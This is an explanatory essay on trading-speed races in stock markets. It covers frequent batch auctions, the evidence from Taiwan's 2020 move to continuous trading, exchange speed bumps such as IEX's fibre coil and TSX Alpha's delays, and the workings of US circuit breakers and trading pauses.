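
The paper shows that slower market makers can also take part, although the fast firms post all the offers in its model. In the example with the £10 share, a slow market maker loses every race, while a fast firm loses nine in ten. With a half-spread of 1.25 pence, the slow market maker earns 3.75 pence from three investors and loses 3.75 pence on the next piece of news, so it breaks even at the same spread that satisfies the fast firms.

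The winners' total profits equalled 0.42 basis points of the value of all trading, where a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent. They equalled 0.53 basis points of the value of trades outside races, so an investor trading £10,000 of shares paid about 53 pence towards the races. The effective spread, a standard measure of what investors pay to trade immediately, averaged just over 3 basis points, or a little more than £3 on the same trade. Removing the races would save about 17% of that cost.

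Extrapolated to share trading worldwide, the stakes came to about $5 billion a year. Budish's 2023 figure, on the order of tens of billions, was for the arms race in general, which also includes futures, bonds and currencies.

The London measurements are the strongest part of this evidence, but they come from one exchange in one autumn, and markets differ in how many exchanges trade the same share and how much prices move. The 17% saving is a calculation that assumes market makers would pass on everything they stopped losing and the new auctions would add no costs. Budish had been proposing those auctions for years, so a check by other researchers would be useful, and the method is open enough for anyone with similar records to repeat it.

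Someone who buys £10,000 of shares and holds them for twenty years won't notice a charge of 53 pence, so half a basis point hardly supports the claim that markets are rigged against ordinary savers. The charge matters more to a pension fund that trades billions of pounds a year, and even more as a measure of the money and skilled labour that firms put into beating a rival by a few microseconds.

### Racing to the deadline

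Every firm would like to send its order just before the auction closes, as bidders often do in online auctions, because it will then have seen the most news. Critics therefore expect a new race to the end of each interval, with firms using the same cables and chips as before.

Firms would probably send many orders late in the interval, but their gain from being later than everyone else is again *d*/*T*. A firm that can wait 100 microseconds longer than its rivals learns only the news of those 100 microseconds, and nothing about its rivals' orders if the exchange keeps them sealed. If the exchange published orders as they came in, the last firm to act could read the others' orders and respond, so speed would be profitable again.

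An exchange could also end each interval at a random moment, as some stock exchanges do with the auction that closes the trading day. This would stop firms from timing their orders to the deadline, but the fastest firm would keep a small advantage because some news will always arrive just before the end.

The advantage is no longer small if auctions are very frequent, a problem that Haas, Khapko and Zoican raised in their own model of fast and slow traders. With an auction every millisecond, a firm that is 100 microseconds faster has the news to itself 10% of the time, and with an auction every 200 microseconds it does so half the time. It may even be better off than in continuous trading, where it would have to share the profit with others about as fast, because a firm that alone has the news faces no competing bids in the auction and can buy at the old price. An exchange that makes the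 interval between auctions as short as possible to please its fastest customers could end up with little benefit. The interval has to be long compared with the difference in speed, *d*, which is hard to know in advance because firms keep their speeds secret.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for an auction costs people who invest for months or years practically nothing. In a continuous market they can trade at once, while with auctions every 100 milliseconds an order waits 50 milliseconds on average, and the price may move in the meantime. For a share whose price typically moves by 20% in a year, the usual movement in 50 milliseconds is about 0.2 basis points, and it is as likely to help the investor as to hurt. The saving that Aquilina and colleagues calculated is more than twice as large and always benefits the investor.

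Waiting for the next auction is a bigger problem for a firm that trades several assets together. A market maker that has just bought the index fund in New York may want to sell the future in Chicago immediately, to protect itself against a fall in the index. If it has to wait, it carries the risk for longer and may charge investors for that. Any such charge grows with the length of the interval, which is a drawback of the one-second auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim had in mind in 2013. By 2015 they were using a tenth of a second as their example.

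Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, say that auctions reduce the speed race but arguably make price discovery less continuous. At ten prices a second, it is hard to see how this would affect anything a person does. It might affect software that uses the latest price of one share to set the price of another, since that latest price could be up to 100 milliseconds old.

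The same paper gives a reason to change the rules rather than appeal for restraint. Trading programs that learn from experience will find out what a market rewards, and if it rewards speed, they will race without being told to. Inverso and colleagues did not test this argument on AI traders, but the model of ten firms leads to the same conclusion, because every firm in it races out of self-interest.

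### An auction next to continuous markets

The model assumes a single exchange. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that the same shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues in the United States. If only one of these switches to auctions, the races will continue on the others. Traders in a hurry, including those who want to act on news before it spreads, will go to a venue that executes orders immediately.

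That need not ruin the auction. Its market makers are safer from sniping, so they can offer a narrower spread, and patient investors should prefer it. But the auction has no firm offer to show between closing times, so a broker who must choose a venue immediately has to compare a firm offer on another exchange with an auction result that may take up to 100 milliseconds. Few brokers will wait to save half a basis point unless their customers expect it or the law requires it.

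Under US rules called Regulation NMS, an exchange generally may not execute a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing if traders can reach the better price immediately. These rules work against frequent batch auctions, which cannot let anyone trade immediately. *Implementation Details for Frequent Batch Auctions* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2014) describes a modified version meant to work under these rules and alongside other venues. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to keep the current system, because they earn money by selling fast connections.

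Until it switched to continuous trading in 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for the whole market, so it did not have to attract investors away from continuous rivals.

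## What happened when Taiwan gave up batch auctions?

On 23 March 2020 the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched all listed shares from an auction every five seconds to continuous matching of orders. The exchange said that no other major market ran auctions throughout the trading day (Taipei Times, 2020). If the theory behind frequent batch auctions is right, market makers should have lost more to faster traders after the switch and charged investors more to make up for it.

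The old system was also close to the one Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed, except that its interval was longer. After each auction the exchange published the volume traded and the unfilled orders at the five best prices on each side.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange announced the date 16 months ahead, in *Continuous trading to be implemented on March 23, 2020* (2018), so the pandemic did not influence it. But the switch came during a crash that had wiped US$340 billion off Taiwanese shares in two weeks, and American share prices hit their low for the year on the same day. A simple comparison of Taiwan before and after would therefore mostly measure the pandemic's effects. The exchange also moved all shares at once, which left no unswitched shares for comparison.

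The stock exchange also introduced new order types that day, such as orders to buy at whatever price is available, and adjusted its rule for pausing trading in a share after a sharp price move. Hedgeweek reported that Taiwan's futures exchange, which had sent out prices eight times a second, would add a real-time feed on the same date. Fast traders use futures prices to predict share prices, so the feed alone could have encouraged sniping.

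### Taiwan compared with Korea

To separate the effects of the switch from those of the pandemic, Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan with South Korea, where trading was continuous throughout. They paired each of the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with a Korean company of similar market value, trading volume and volatility. They compared the period from November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the months of the crash. They attributed any change in Taiwan beyond the change in Korea to the switch. The results were similar when they included the crash months.

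An auction has no standing offers to measure a spread from, so the researchers used the best orders left unfilled after each auction. If the highest unfilled bid was NT$9.99 and the lowest unfilled asking price was NT$10.00, they counted a spread of one cent.

They also split the effective spread into two parts. The price impact measures adverse selection, based on how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. The rest, the realised spread, covers the market maker's equipment costs, the risk of holding shares, and any profit.

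| Measure | Before | After | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact (basis points) | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realised spread (basis points) | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread (basis points) | 22.38 | 23.50 | +5.1% |
| Quoted spread (basis points) | 23.05 | 24.48 | +13.3% |
| Shares on offer at the best price (thousands) | 428 | 323 | −3.4% |

The effective spread is the cost of buying shares and later selling them. On NT$100,000 of shares, an investor paid about NT$235 after the switch, up from NT$224. Market makers lost NT$84 of the NT$235 to price movements, up from NT$47 before the switch, and kept NT$151, down from NT$177. A single purchase or sale cost half as much as the round trip.

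Adverse selection rose by 81% in the raw figures, but the estimated effect of the switch is less than half of that. The pandemic explains part of the difference. The method may explain another part, because the researchers held trading volume and volatility constant even though the switch itself seems to have raised both by 5 to 6%.

The rise in total cost is much less certain than the rise in adverse selection. The effective spread is the sum of price impact and the realised spread. Price impact rose by an estimated 1.7 basis points or so and the realised spread fell by about 1.9, which would make trading slightly cheaper. Yet the separate estimate for the effective spread shows trading 1.1 basis points more expensive. The researchers estimated each measure on its own scale and converted the results using averages, so the parts need not add up, but the mismatch is as large as the effect.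 Given the margin of error, the rise in the effective spread could also be anywhere from almost nothing to about 10%.

Results differed between busy and quiet shares. In the most-traded third of the sample, adverse selection rose by 39% and the quoted spread widened clearly. In the least-traded third, adverse selection rose by 33%, but a fall in the realised spread offset this and investors paid about the same as before. For the middle third, the estimates in the November 2021 draft are identical to those for the whole sample on all six measures, which looks like a copying error.

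Total trading volume rose by 5.8% relative to Korea. Indriawan and colleagues suggest that higher costs may have driven away some ordinary investors while sniping more than replaced their trades. The data do not identify who traded, so this is a conjecture. If correct, it would explain why an exchange that earns fees on every trade might prefer continuous trading even if its customers do not.

Faster trading might also have brought prices closer to what shares are worth. The researchers tested this by measuring how well a share's last price change predicted its next one and how slowly its price followed the rest of the market. One of their four main measures improved, and the other three did not change significantly.

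The comparison with South Korea probably understates the effect of Taiwan's switch. South Korea banned short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) a week before the switch, and the ban outlasted the study. Such bans usually widen spreads. If this one did, it raised Korean costs and made Taiwan's rise look smaller by comparison.

Taiwan also taxes share sales at 30 basis points, or 15 for market makers. A firm that sniped an offer and resold the shares would lose money unless the price had moved by more than the tax. The average price impact was 8 basis points, well below either rate. In a country without the tax, continuous trading might encourage more sniping than it did in Taiwan. Because the tax discourages sniping, some of the rise in price impact may have had other causes.

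Shkilko's university page still lists the paper as a working paper, under revision for the journal Management Science.

### The opposite verdict

Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest market makers, studied the same switch in *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022). It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and concluded that continuous trading was better on almost every count.

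| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 100 largest | All listed shares |
| Period | Three months on each side, without February to April 2020 | A year on each side |
| Comparison | 100 matched Korean companies | The Hong Kong exchange |
| Cost of trading | Effective spread up 5.1% | Spreads lower, judged by price swings over two minutes |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best price | More than doubled over the five best prices |
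| Volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |
| Volatility | Daily price range up 5.4% | Two-minute volatility down 18% |

The disagreement on volume comes mostly from arithmetic. Daily trading rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and Citadel Securities subtracted one from the other to get 15%. Dividing 1.95 by 1.80 instead gives an increase of about 8% relative to Hong Kong, close to the Korean comparison.

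Both findings about the shares on offer could be true, since there may have been slightly fewer at the best price and many more at the prices behind it. In the Citadel Securities figures, the number of shares at the five best prices rose from about 600,000 to 1.3 million, while Hong Kong's hardly changed. But the firm measured distance from the last traded price before the switch and from the midpoint between the best buy and sell offers after it. Records taken after an auction also include only the orders that failed to trade, so they miss shares that were available a moment earlier. These differences make the increase look larger than it was, though I don't expect them to explain all of a four- or fivefold rise in the 30 busiest stocks.

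Citadel Securities' cost figures are harder to accept. Auctions show no spread, so the firm used price swings over two minutes as a substitute and reported that these fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. Annualized, either number would put Taiwanese price volatility below 3%, which is impossible for ordinary volatility in a period that included the crash. The firm must have calculated something else, and its lower estimate of investors' savings, NT$550 million a year, depends on that calculation. The higher estimate, about NT$1.4 billion, rests on a spread that narrowed by 0.2 basis points, which the firm counted as NT$2 saved on every NT$100,000 traded.

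The two studies measured volatility differently, one by a day's full price range and the other by price movements within two minutes, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. *The Effects of Trading Methods on Volatility and Liquidity* (Chang, Hsu and colleagues, 1999), an older study of the same exchange, found that volatility under auctions was about half that under continuous trading.

Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in the answer, because auctions would make much of its investment in speed worthless. It cites the Korean study for the number of large exchanges that trade continuously, but does not discuss that study's contrary results. Indriawan and colleagues had public research grants and thank Budish and Shim, among many others, for comments. The Korean study is more careful than Citadel's, mainly because it measures spreads directly and matches individual companies.

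Roberto Riccò and Kai Wang wrote a separate study of the switch. Citadel Securities quotes only its remark that Taiwan's auctions closely resembled the proposed design.

### Shorter intervals and older switches

Several exchanges had moved from auctions to continuous trading before Taiwan did, and their investors mostly seem to have gained. *Call Auction Frequency and Market Quality* (Twu and Wang, 2017) lists studies of Tel Aviv, Paris, Frankfurt and Warsaw. Many of them found that share prices rose when a company moved to continuous trading, partly because its shares became easier to trade. Larger companies appeared to benefit more, and volatility did not change significantly. But exchanges often chose which companies to move, and may have picked those with good prospects.

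The older auctions were far less frequent. In Tel Aviv, for example, 29 companies moved from a single auction a day to nearly continuous trading, and their trading volume rose. A share whose price typically moves by 20% in a year moves by about 126 basis points in a day, so an investor who missed the auction faced a serious risk by waiting for the next one. The same share moves by about 2 basis points, a tenth of the effective spread, in five seconds of Taiwanese trading. Ending the auctions therefore spared Taiwan's investors much less risk than it spared Tel Aviv's, and it removed the protection that auctions give against sniping.

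Taiwan had already shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 20 in 2010, to 15 in 2013, and to 10 and then 5 in 2014. Twu and Wang compared the six months before and after each cut for 80 to 89 large companies. Their main measure of liquidity was how far a share's price moved over a day for a given value of trading. This fell by almost 40% over the four cuts, from 6.77 to 4.10, so liquidity improved overall. But the first cut made it slightly worse, and only the cuts to 15 and 5 seconds brought clear gains.

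Liquidity was best with 5 seconds between auctions, stability with 10 and price efficiency with 25. Twu and Wang gave the three equal weight and ranked 5 seconds first overall, but a regulator who cared mainly about efficiency would have chosen 25. Twu and Wang adjusted for market conditions but had no foreign shares to compare with, so other changes over those five years may have contributed to the results.

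The share of auctions that produced a trade fell from about 80% when they ran every 25 seconds to 37% when they ran every 5 seconds. So for a company whose shares rarely traded, most auctions had nothing to execute, and ending them changed little. This fits the later finding that shares in the least-traded third of companies cost about the same to trade after the switch.

Twu and Wang also used two theoretical models to estimate the best interval, but the results are too far apart to be much help to an exchange choosing one. The first model gave one to three seconds, and they suggested about two. The second gave 13 to 78 milliseconds, and they thought an interval that short might start a new race for speed.

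Nobody has tested auctions every tenth of a second on a whole market. Such auctions would keep most of the protection against sniping and let market makers adjust their holdings 50 times as often as Taiwan's auctions did. If slow adjustment made the realised spread larger before 2020, more frequent auctions should bring most of the saving without the rise in adverse selection. But the realised spread may have fallen for other reasons, such as more competition between market makers or equipment costs spread over more trades. Indriawan and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

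### Auctions beside continuous markets

European investors can already use very short auctions, called periodic auctions, but the same shares trade continuously elsewhere at the same time. These auctions grew after EU rules in 2018 limited trading in dark pools, venues that do not display orders. Many start when suitable orders arrive instead of at fixed times. Many also take their price limits from the best offers on the continuous exchanges, so their prices depend on the kind of market they would replace.

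Periodic auctions can show whether investors choose to wait when they could trade continuously instead, and whether traders rush to the end of the interval. Comparing trading costs is less informative because patient investors may move to the auctions while traders with urgent news stay on the continuous exchange. Market makers there then face more adverse selection and widen their spreads, so the auctions look cheap even if investors as a whole pay the same as before.

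Indriawan and colleagues are cautious about evidence from Europe because of this movement of customers. They expect the same problem in the United States, where the exchange operator Cboe won approval in March 2021 to run auctions alongside continuous trading on BYX, one of its smaller exchanges.

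## What do speed bumps on exchanges change?

An exchange that wants to weaken the race for speed can add a speed bump to continuous trading instead of adopting auctions. Who benefits depends on whose messages the bump delays and what happens during the delay.

| Design | Whose messages wait | Example | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay on everyone | All traders, equally | IEX in the United States, 350 microseconds | People whose orders the exchange itself reprices during the delay |
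| Delay on takers only | Traders who accept an existing offer | TSX Alpha in Canada, at first 1 to 3 milliseconds | Market makers fast enough to change their offers during the delay |
| Random delay on everyone | All traders, by different amounts | ParFX, a currency platform, 20 to 80 milliseconds | Traders slightly slower than the fastest |

### How IEX uses 350 microseconds

IEX delays all traders equally, and the delay helps only because IEX's own computer keeps working in the meantime. *In the Matter of the Application of Investors' Exchange, LLC* (2016), the SEC order that registered IEX as an exchange, describes the route. Traders connect in Secaucus, New Jersey, and their messages pass through a 38-mile coil of optical fiber before going on to the trading computer in Weehawken. Light takes about 300 microseconds to travel through the coil, and the rest of the route brings the total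 to 350. Confirmations return the same way, so a trader waits at least 700 microseconds to learn whether an order succeeded. Incoming price data from other exchanges skip the coil.

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy shares at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer across all American exchanges. It leaves a hidden "pegged" order with IEX, which moves the order whenever the midpoint moves. The best bid is $10.00 and the best offer is $10.02, so the fund's order stands at $10.01. Then both prices fall by 2 cents on another exchange. The times in the table are invented, except for the 350 microseconds.

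| Microseconds after the fall | Event |
|---|---|
| 200 | A fast firm's order to sell at $10.01 reaches Secaucus and enters the coil |
| 300 | Data on the new prices reach IEX's computer directly |
| 350 | IEX finishes moving the fund's order to $9.99 |
| 550 | The sell order leaves the coil and finds nobody willing to pay $10.01 |

Without the coil, the sell order would have arrived first, and the fund would have paid $10.01 for shares now worth about $9.99, a loss of $20 on 1,000 shares. The delay is slightly longer than any trip between the exchanges' New Jersey data centres. Those trips take 185 to 341 microseconds, according to *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Rosenbaum, 2026), a court ruling on IEX.

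The coil did not protect ordinary displayed orders from sniping. Suppose a market maker shows an offer at $10.00 and prices elsewhere rise to $10.01. In 2016 IEX could not reprice that offer on its own, so the market maker's cancellation and a sniper's order both had to go through the coil. The SEC accepted that the two would race to Secaucus, a point Budish had made in a letter about the application.

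The SEC received 474 comments on the application, and Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Citadel Securities were among the critics. Several complained that IEX's own routing broker, which forwards unfilled orders to other exchanges, would skip the coil and so beat rival brokers. IEX changed the design so that its router would also wait 350 microseconds.

The critics also asked whether a delayed quote could be protected. Regulation NMS requires other exchanges to respect a quote only if traders can accept it immediately. In June 2016 the SEC decided that a quote with an intentional delay could still count as immediate if the delay was "so short as to not frustrate the purposes" of the rule. It had earlier suggested that delays under one millisecond might qualify, according to a letter from Hudson River Trading, a high-frequency firm that objected.

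### Moving displayed prices

In 2019 IEX proposed to protect displayed orders too, with an order type called D-Limit (Discretionary Limit). IEX's computer uses a published formula, the "crumbling quote indicator", to predict from other exchanges' prices when the best bid or offer is about to change. When it predicts a change, the indicator switches on for that share for two milliseconds, and IEX moves D-Limit orders to a safer price, usually a penny away. The market maker's offer at $10.00 becomes an offer at $10.01 while the sniper's order is still in the coil.

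The SEC approved D-Limit in 2020. Citadel Securities asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the approval, and the court refused in July 2022. *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Walker, 2022), the court's opinion, sets out the main evidence. On average, the indicator was on for 1.64 seconds a day, or 0.007% of the trading day, but 24% of the trading in IEX's displayed orders took place in those moments. That share is close to the 22% of London trading that Aquilina and colleagues attributed to races, although they measured something different. In a second set of IEX data, the indicator was on for 0.026% of the trading day in January 2020 and 0.125%, or 29 seconds, during the crash of March 2020. Those moments again accounted for between 22% and 24% of displayed trading.

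Citadel Securities said these numbers showed only that trading comes in bursts. An investor's large order, sent to every exchange at once, could switch the indicator on, and the part sent to IEX would then arrive after the price had moved. The SEC replied that brokers can send the IEX part slightly early so that all the parts arrive together, and generally do. Walker agreed and added that nobody trades so often within particular two-millisecond windows without incredible luck or incredible technology. The objection still has some force because IEX's figures do not separate snipers from brokers who timed their orders badly, so the 24% is an upper limit on the sniping that the indicator catches.

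Citadel Securities also argued that nothing deliberately delayed can be immediate. Walker answered that "immediate" describes time, not intention, and that a child told to tidy her room immediately has still obeyed if she blinks once before starting. The judges had to decide only whether the SEC had acted reasonably and explained itself, so their ruling does not show that D-Limit made trading cheaper.

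### IEX Options

The SEC approved a similar system for options in September 2025, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the approval on 29 May 2026, again over Citadel Securities' objections. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares and 1.5 million options, so when one share price moves, a market maker may have to change hundreds or thousands of option prices before snipers trade at the old ones. Market makers account for more than 99% of the open orders and quotes in options.

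Only market makers that register with IEX Options can use the protection. IEX cancels or moves their quotes if the software predicts a price change that would hurt them, but leaves the quotes in place if the change would help them. Citadel Securities called this a "rigged game". Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* reports that the SEC acknowledged that some market makers would benefit directly and other traders would not. Rosenbaum replied that the law forbids only unfair discrimination, and that the SEC could reasonably expect investors to share the benefit through better prices and larger offers.

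The evidence was thinner than for D-Limit because IEX Options had not opened when the court ruled, so nobody could measure how much of its trading would happen at out-of-date prices. The SEC relied on its experience with shares and on letters, including five from options market makers that described sniping as common and costly. One of them spent at least $10 million a year to reduce it. Another, Volant Trading, said the expense of keeping up had driven it out of the business.

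IEX estimated that the system would affect its quotes for less than 0.001% of the day on average, but for up to 0.2%, or 47 seconds, for some options. Citadel Securities wanted the SEC to count how many ordinary investors' orders would arrive during that time, using a database that takes in more than 400 billion records a day. The court thought this was too much to ask of an agency that had 90 days to decide. The question was still sensible, and IEX's own records should be enough to answer it after some months of trading.

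### Delaying only the takers

In September 2015, TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange owned by TMX Group, introduced a different kind of speed bump that delayed orders to accept an existing offer by a random one to three milliseconds. Market makers could avoid the delay by using "post-only" orders, which add an offer to the order book but never accept one.

Suppose a broker wants to buy 3,000 shares for a client and sends orders for 1,000 to each of three exchanges, one of them Alpha. The other two orders execute immediately. A fast market maker sees those trades, guesses that a large buyer is active and withdraws its 1,000 shares from Alpha while the third order is still waiting. The broker has to buy the rest at a higher price. A slower market maker on Alpha misses the signal and sells at the old price.

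The random delay stops the broker from timing the third order as it could on IEX. If the broker sends that order two milliseconds early, it takes effect anywhere from one millisecond before the other orders to one millisecond after them. If it takes effect late, the shares on Alpha may be gone, and if it takes effect early, the trade on Alpha alerts market makers on the other two exchanges.

Chen, Foley and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that fast market makers on Alpha earned more after the change, at the expense of other market makers and overall market quality. The harm was greatest in shares whose market makers were already most exposed to adverse selection. In the 2016 version, they reported that costs rose across the whole market for traders who accept existing offers. Foley, in a polemical article for Markets Media, also cited wider quoted spreads and lower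 total profits for market makers.

A delay on one exchange can raise trading costs on others by drawing away the customers who are safest for market makers to trade with. Take the £10 share from the first section, with three ordinary trades for every sniped one and a break-even spread of 2.5 pence. If one of the three ordinary trades moves to the exchange with the delay, market makers elsewhere have only two to cover the same loss, and the spread must rise to 3.3 pence. Chen and colleagues found that the speed bump sorted orders between venues in this way.

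Other researchers disagree about the harm. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) calls the evidence on speed bumps mixed and cites a 2018 study of Alpha by Anderson, Andrews and colleagues that found no direct effect on the bid-ask spread. Alpha changed its fees in the same redesign, which makes the effect of the delay hard to isolate. Alpha was also small, with about 5.4% of Canadian trades according to Markets Media. I find the account of who gained on Alpha more convincing than the claim about the whole market, because that account follows directly from Alpha's design.

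In Wealth Professional's *TSX Alpha is under scrutiny from Australian academics*, TMX argued that nobody had to trade on Alpha. Canadian regulators did not protect its quotes, so brokers could ignore them. By November 2023, Alpha had replaced the random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond (TSX, 2023). A broker can now send its Alpha order exactly one millisecond before its orders to other exchanges, although market makers with exempt orders keep their head start over anyone who doesn't do this.

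American regulators have refused delays of this kind for shares. The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed one in 2017 but did not get approval. The consultancy Greenwich Associates thought the main reason was that the exchange's quotes would have been protected while the delay discriminated against one group of traders.

In February 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by Cboe's EDGA exchange to delay takers by four milliseconds. The delay would have let a market maker with a fibre link from Chicago catch up with a sniper using microwave, who is a little over two milliseconds ahead.

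A few months later, the SEC approved D-Limit after rejecting EDGA, and Walker lists its reasons for treating them differently. Cboe had produced no evidence of latency arbitrage on EDGA. EDGA's delay was about eleven times as long as IEX's and applied only to takers. It would have let market makers change their prices at will all day, whereas IEX follows a published formula that takes effect for a second or two. Chen and Foley also distinguished the two designs and wrote to the SEC in support of IEX.

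### Random delays for currencies and futures

Some currency platforms delay everyone by a random amount. ParFX holds each order for 20 to 80 milliseconds. EBS, a larger platform, collects messages for one to three milliseconds and then processes them in random order. Traders call this a latency floor, because speed differences smaller than the delay hardly matter.

Suppose two firms race to trade, one is 100 microseconds faster, and the platform delays each order by a separate random time between one and three milliseconds. The faster firm would win about 55% of the races instead of all of them. With a lead of 10 microseconds, a typical winning margin in London, it would win 50.5%, and few firms would pay for a new cable to gain half a percentage point.

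A market maker gains much less from a random delay. If it wants to withdraw an offer while nine rivals try to snipe it, it has one chance in ten of coming first, just as in the model of ten equally fast firms. Sniping continues, and the bid-ask spread has to cover the losses. Firms may also waste money in new ways. If every message gets its own random delay, a firm that sends the same order ten times has ten chances to come first. To prevent this, the platform has to draw lots among firms instead of messages.

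Some futures exchanges have preferred to delay takers. In 2019 the CFTC, which regulates American futures, let ICE Futures U.S. impose a three-millisecond delay on orders in its gold and silver contracts that would accept an existing offer. Nine months later the SEC rejected a similar delay for shares on EDGA.

### What happened when it rained

Weather provides evidence about speed that does not depend on any exchange's design. Heavy rain weakens the microwave signals that carry prices between Chicago and New York. The competing networks follow nearly the same path, so one storm can interrupt several at once and force their users to switch to slower fibre.

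Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, treated storms that disrupted microwave trading links as a natural experiment. Rain over Ohio has no obvious bearing on the value of American shares, so if trading costs change during a storm, the lost speed advantage is the likely reason. They found that adverse selection and trading costs both fell while the links were down.

This is good evidence that unequal speed makes trading more expensive. It compares the same shares in dry and wet weather, so it does not depend on matching one country with another, as the Taiwanese comparison did. But firms know that a storm will pass, so they do not close their microwave businesses, whereas a permanent speed bump gives them time to adapt, as the fast market makers on Alpha did. The storms also removed a few firms' speed advantage without making anyone wait, so they provide little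 evidence about which kind of delay an exchange should choose.

### Can a broker rely on the price it sees?

In 2016 the data company Markit warned the SEC that letting exchanges reprice displayed orders during a delay would create "maybe" quotations, prices that might be gone when an order arrived. The SEC replied that the warning did not apply because IEX would reprice only hidden orders, which are not part of its public quote. Four years later, the SEC approved D-Limit, an IEX order type that allows displayed orders to be repriced.

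For most investors the risk is small. An order that reaches IEX at a random moment has about one chance in 14,000 of finding the indicator on, or one in 800 at the rate of March 2020, and the price usually moves by a penny. These odds assume random arrival, but people trade more when prices are moving, and a broker that doesn't allow for the coil's delay can switch the indicator on with its own purchases elsewhere. IEX deliberately makes its displayed price unreliable for firms trying to trade on the same signal it uses.

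IEX's speed bump most clearly helps people who leave orders there and cannot afford the fastest equipment, at the expense of the firms that used to trade against their out-of-date prices. Other investors gain only if market makers respond with narrower spreads or larger offers. The SEC predicted that they would, but neither court had to check that prediction.

On Alpha, ordinary brokers bore more of the cost, because the delay gave market makers time to react to the rest of a client's order. Canadian brokers that disliked this could send their orders elsewhere. American brokers have less choice about IEX because, although it has only about 3% of the market for shares, other exchanges must respect its quotes whenever they are the best available.

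## Do trading halts buy time or start a rush?

A trading halt, unlike a speed bump, lasts long enough for people to act. But investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

### How American halts work

American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after share prices fell by more than a fifth on one day in October 1987. The current circuit breakers compare the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, with its previous day's close. A separate system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, keeps trades in each share within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes.

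| Rule | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | Index down 7% before 3:25 p.m. | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | Index down 13% before 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | Index down 20% at any time | Trading ends for the day |
| Price band, shares of large companies above $3 | Price stuck for 15 seconds at 5% above or below the recent average | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes |
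| Price band, other shares above $3 | The same, at 10% | The same |

Suppose a broker mistypes an order and offers 500,000 shares of a large company at any price, when the stock has been trading at $20. Without a price band, the order would run through every bid in the order book, down to token bids of a penny like those of May 2010. The band stops the selling at $19. If buyers buy the remaining shares within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, the exchange pauses trading in the stock, collects orders and reopens with an auction at a single price.

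Greenwald and Stein's *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991) gives the standard argument for halting a whole market. In a crash, a pension fund may think shares are cheap but not buy because it can't tell what price its order will get. A halt lets it see how many shares are for sale, check for bad news, and raise cash. The argument works only if buyers lack time. If prices fell because companies are worth less, a halt delays the fall and stops people who have to sell that day from selling.

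### Four halts in March 2020

Between 1997 and 2020 the market-wide rules never took effect. Then they stopped trading four times in eight trading days, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Start of the halt | Index at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | Down 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | Down 5.2% |

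In its official review in March 2021, a working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute pause, and the SEC made the rules permanent the following year.

The closing prices give the review only modest support. On three of the four days, the index closed lower than when trading stopped. It never reached the second threshold, but nobody knows whether it would have without the first halt. Four halts in ten days are too few to settle the matter, and the exchanges were reviewing their own rule.

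The halt of 16 March also fits the theory badly. The US Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday evening, so investors had all night to consider the cut. They probably learned little from fifteen more minutes on Monday morning. The halt may still have helped exchanges gather orders, because it interrupted the auctions that open the day's trading.

### Pauses in single shares

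On 24 August 2015 the US stock market opened sharply lower after a plunge in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 fell by about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt, but the price bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each.

Exchange-traded funds were the worst affected. Market makers estimate a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds, and they trade those shares to limit their own risk. That morning many of those shares had not opened or were paused, so market makers pulled back from trading the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about a quarter at its lowest point, while a bigger fund tracking the same index fell by less than 8%.

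The rules then slowed the recovery. If a fund reopened at a price far too low, the next band formed around that price. Buyers who pushed the price back towards its proper value soon hit the top of the band and caused another pause. Exchanges later changed the reopening procedure. An auction now waits for more orders if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, and no other exchange trades the share until its home exchange has reopened.

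Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, used Nasdaq's order book and a comparison group to separate the usual effect of single-share pauses from that of the price moves that caused them. Pauses interrupted price trends, made market makers revise their positions and helped prices reflect information. But volatility was higher and bid-ask spreads were wider afterwards, so the pauses did not calm the market. Traders also behaved differently when a pause was merely possible, as the magnet effect predicts.

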